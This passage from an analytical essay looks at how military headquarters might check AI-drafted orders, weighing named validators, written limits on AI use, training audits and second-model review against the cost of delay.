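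By this definition, an unchecked bridge capacity in a draft estimate becomes a debt only when planners choose a route over the bridge. The debt grows when the battalions receive a warning order with that route, and again when the supply section places its fuel on the far bank, because a correction would then force all of them to change their plans.

Scientists can often make up for a skipped check later by correcting or withdrawing a paper. A military staff may lose that chance once its subordinates start to carry out the order. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to confirm the bridge's capacity with the engineers, and the convoy leaves at 02:00 and passes the last turn-off to a stronger bridge at 03:10. A check started at 02:45 would end at 03:05, in time to redirect the convoy if the radio works, but one started at 03:00 would end ten minutes after the convoy had passed the turn-off.

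The missed check then disappears from the backlog, although nobody has done it. Suppose a section receives six drafts a day that each need 40 minutes of checking, but has only three hours a day to check them, so it falls an hour behind every day. If subordinates carry out each order within a day, the section has no reason to keep old checks on its list, and the list never gets much longer than an hour's work. A commander reading the list would not see that the section skips a quarter of its checking.

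Celik and Al-Hashimi propose "decision gates", points at which an accountable person either has the outstanding checks done or explicitly accepts the risk of going ahead without them. They don't want people to check everything, since research would come to a halt. The Army's planning process has several points that could serve as gates, such as the first warning order, the choice of a course of action and the signing of the order.

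Celik and Al-Hashimi also propose a map of the project that links each claim to its sources and to everything that depends on it, with a named reviewer for each important claim. When the bridge capacity changes, staff can use the map to find the affected route, convoy table and fuel site. They would have to limit it to perhaps a dozen key facts, or keeping it up to date would take more time than it saves. Recording the latest time at which each postponed check could still make a difference would also help. The framework was designed for research teams, and Celik and Al-Hashimi have not tested it in a headquarters.

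### Replacing the general reminder

GenAI.mil already reminds users to double-check everything it provides, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expects all personnel to use AI every day. Checking everything would take up much of the time that AI saves, so most users probably decide for themselves what to check.

Such reminders do not seem to work well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People found more errors when they read a description of where the AI tended to fail, though the evidence is still limited. Links to sources also helped, probably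 because they made checking easier.

A headquarters could therefore replace the reminder with a short list of known weak points. The list could start with the four kinds of error that the section chiefs caught at Fort Polk. It would take seconds to read and direct the check to where it is most useful, but it wouldn't help staff catch a new kind of error.

### Five proposed rules

The Fort Polk captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, want units to name validators and write down limits on AI in advance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when and where their staffs may use AI to support decisions. Headquarters could also audit past drafts during training or have a second AI model review each draft.

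| Rule | Time needed before a deadline | Failure it addresses | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named validator for each class of product | The check itself, plus any wait for the validator | Everyone assumes that somebody else has checked | Section chiefs caught errors at Fort Polk, with no comparison group |
| Written limits on AI use | Time to write the reserved parts by hand | A hurried staff relaxes its standards | The Fort Polk brigade kept to such limits, with no comparison group |
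| Criteria based on context and risk | A few minutes to confirm that they still apply | Staff use a tool in conditions that don't suit it | CSET recommends them but reports no trial |
| Audits of past drafts | None, if done in training | Nobody knows the error rate | Civilian financial briefs |
| Second model as reviewer | Minutes, plus time to look into its objections | Slips that a tired reader overlooks | Civilian tasks, with mixed results |

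**Named validators.** Requiring a named person to validate each draft can create a queue. If the supply officer has to validate six drafts that take 40 minutes each, the last one waits more than three hours. Every validator therefore needs a deputy, which a staff that has lost its redundancy may not have. The captains also want version control, since otherwise the supply officer might approve the fourth version of a table while the staff sends out the sixth. They think a brigade that adopts AI without such discipline is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it at all, but their exercise didn't test this strong claim.

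Canter suggests adding dedicated quality-assurance staff for AI. They would know the model's typical mistakes but might not recognize an implausible fuel figure, so they could assist a supply officer but not replace one. Hiring them would also require new positions in a headquarters that may be cutting positions.

People who write limits on AI weeks before an exercise can consider what an error would do to a platoon, while at three in the morning during the exercise they may think mainly of their deadline. The captains would bar AI from writing the commander's intent and other products that need a commander's approval unless a person explicitly validates them. They don't say what counts as validation, so glancing at a product and signing it might be enough.

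A written rule could also protect a minimum time for checking, such as half an hour, which is about 2 percent of a brigade's 24 hours. This is the most direct defense against the sequence described earlier, because leaders would have to change the rule openly before using that time for something else. The captains also want staffs to rehearse without AI, in case the network fails. This slows the exercise, but it lets officers practice the skills they need to recognize a bad draft.

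CSET notes that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. A tool that predicts movement times well on dry roads may be far off in snow. A commander could allow it for ordinary road marches but require a manual calculation after heavy snowfall or for any movement near planned artillery fire. But conditions change during an operation, and somebody has to notice when the tool is no longer allowed.

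CSET also proposes that units train and certify the people who operate such tools, and appoint an officer to document AI errors. The error records may be the most useful of all these proposals for the cost model. If a company commander takes two minutes to report a mistake in an order instead of quietly fixing it, the headquarters can improve its estimate of the error rate.

**Audits in training.** After an exercise, a staff can compare an order with what happened. If vehicles recorded their positions, the staff can see how long each movement took, which comparing documents wouldn't show. An audit should cover both the AI's draft and the order that went out. Suppose 20 drafts contained eight errors and five remained in the final orders. The validators would have caught only three, giving the commander good reason to examine how they check. An audit this small can show that a brigade's checks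 are weak, but the brigade can't audit the much larger number of drafts needed to justify dropping them.

GenAI.mil makes such records harder to keep because users can choose among several models. A staff has to note which model wrote each draft, or it will calculate an average error rate that may not apply to any of them.

**A second model.** The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* recommends using the different models to get a first, second and third opinion. These opinions are not fully independent, because the models may rely on the same faulty source. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain an error, and a second model catches 80 percent of the errors that don't come from a shared source. If none do, two bad drafts remain. If five of the errors come from an outdated report that both models use, the second model misses those five and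 one of the others, so six remain.

The second model's objections also take time. If it raises ten and each takes an officer three minutes to resolve, the review takes half an hour, even if only two are valid. Lijo's experiments showed that a reviewer with a misleading estimate of the error rate may hardly check at all. Computing capacity is also limited. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "We don't have the capacity" at the conference Harper covered. Sending every draft through three models would add to that shortage.

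### When delay is the greater danger

Critics of fixed rules can reply that military staffs are already too slow. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the United States needs smaller, AI-enabled staffs to keep its advantage over China, and that AI cuts the time for decisions from days to minutes. Canter has seen cases at the Pentagon where being late was the worst possible outcome.

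A checking rule can do harm when time is short. Suppose an enemy column will leave a river crossing in 40 minutes, and the artillery needs 15 minutes to prepare. If the rule requires staff to check every order for 30 minutes, the guns will be ready five minutes too late. An unchecked order with a 10 percent chance of being wrong might be much better than no order, unless the likely error would put friendly troops under fire.

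This is a good argument against a rule that sets the same checking time for every order, but a weaker one against a rule that lists the items to check. The staff in the example could spend four minutes checking the target's location and the positions of friendly units, leave the rest unread, and still have the guns ready with 21 minutes to spare. A rule agreed on beforehand can even save time, because nobody has to argue about what to check while the column is leaving.

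The rule can also let the commander waive a specific check. The order would then mark the unchecked items so that the units receiving it know what to look at themselves. Celik and Al-Hashimi's decision gates allow for the same kind of explicit acceptance, which would take less than a minute. Canter suggests that software could detect when a delay would do more harm than incomplete coordination, but wants it to follow explicit rules written by people, so that others can trace who accepted the risk. One such rule might waive the review of an order's background paragraphs if the order takes effect within an hour.

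Commanders might start to waive checks out of habit, so the staff should count the waivers. A headquarters that waives a required check in 3 of 60 orders is probably dealing with real emergencies. If it waives the check in 40 of 60, including on quiet days, its schedule no longer leaves enough time for the check. Its leaders then have to allow more time, add people who can check, or show from an audit that the check was unnecessary.
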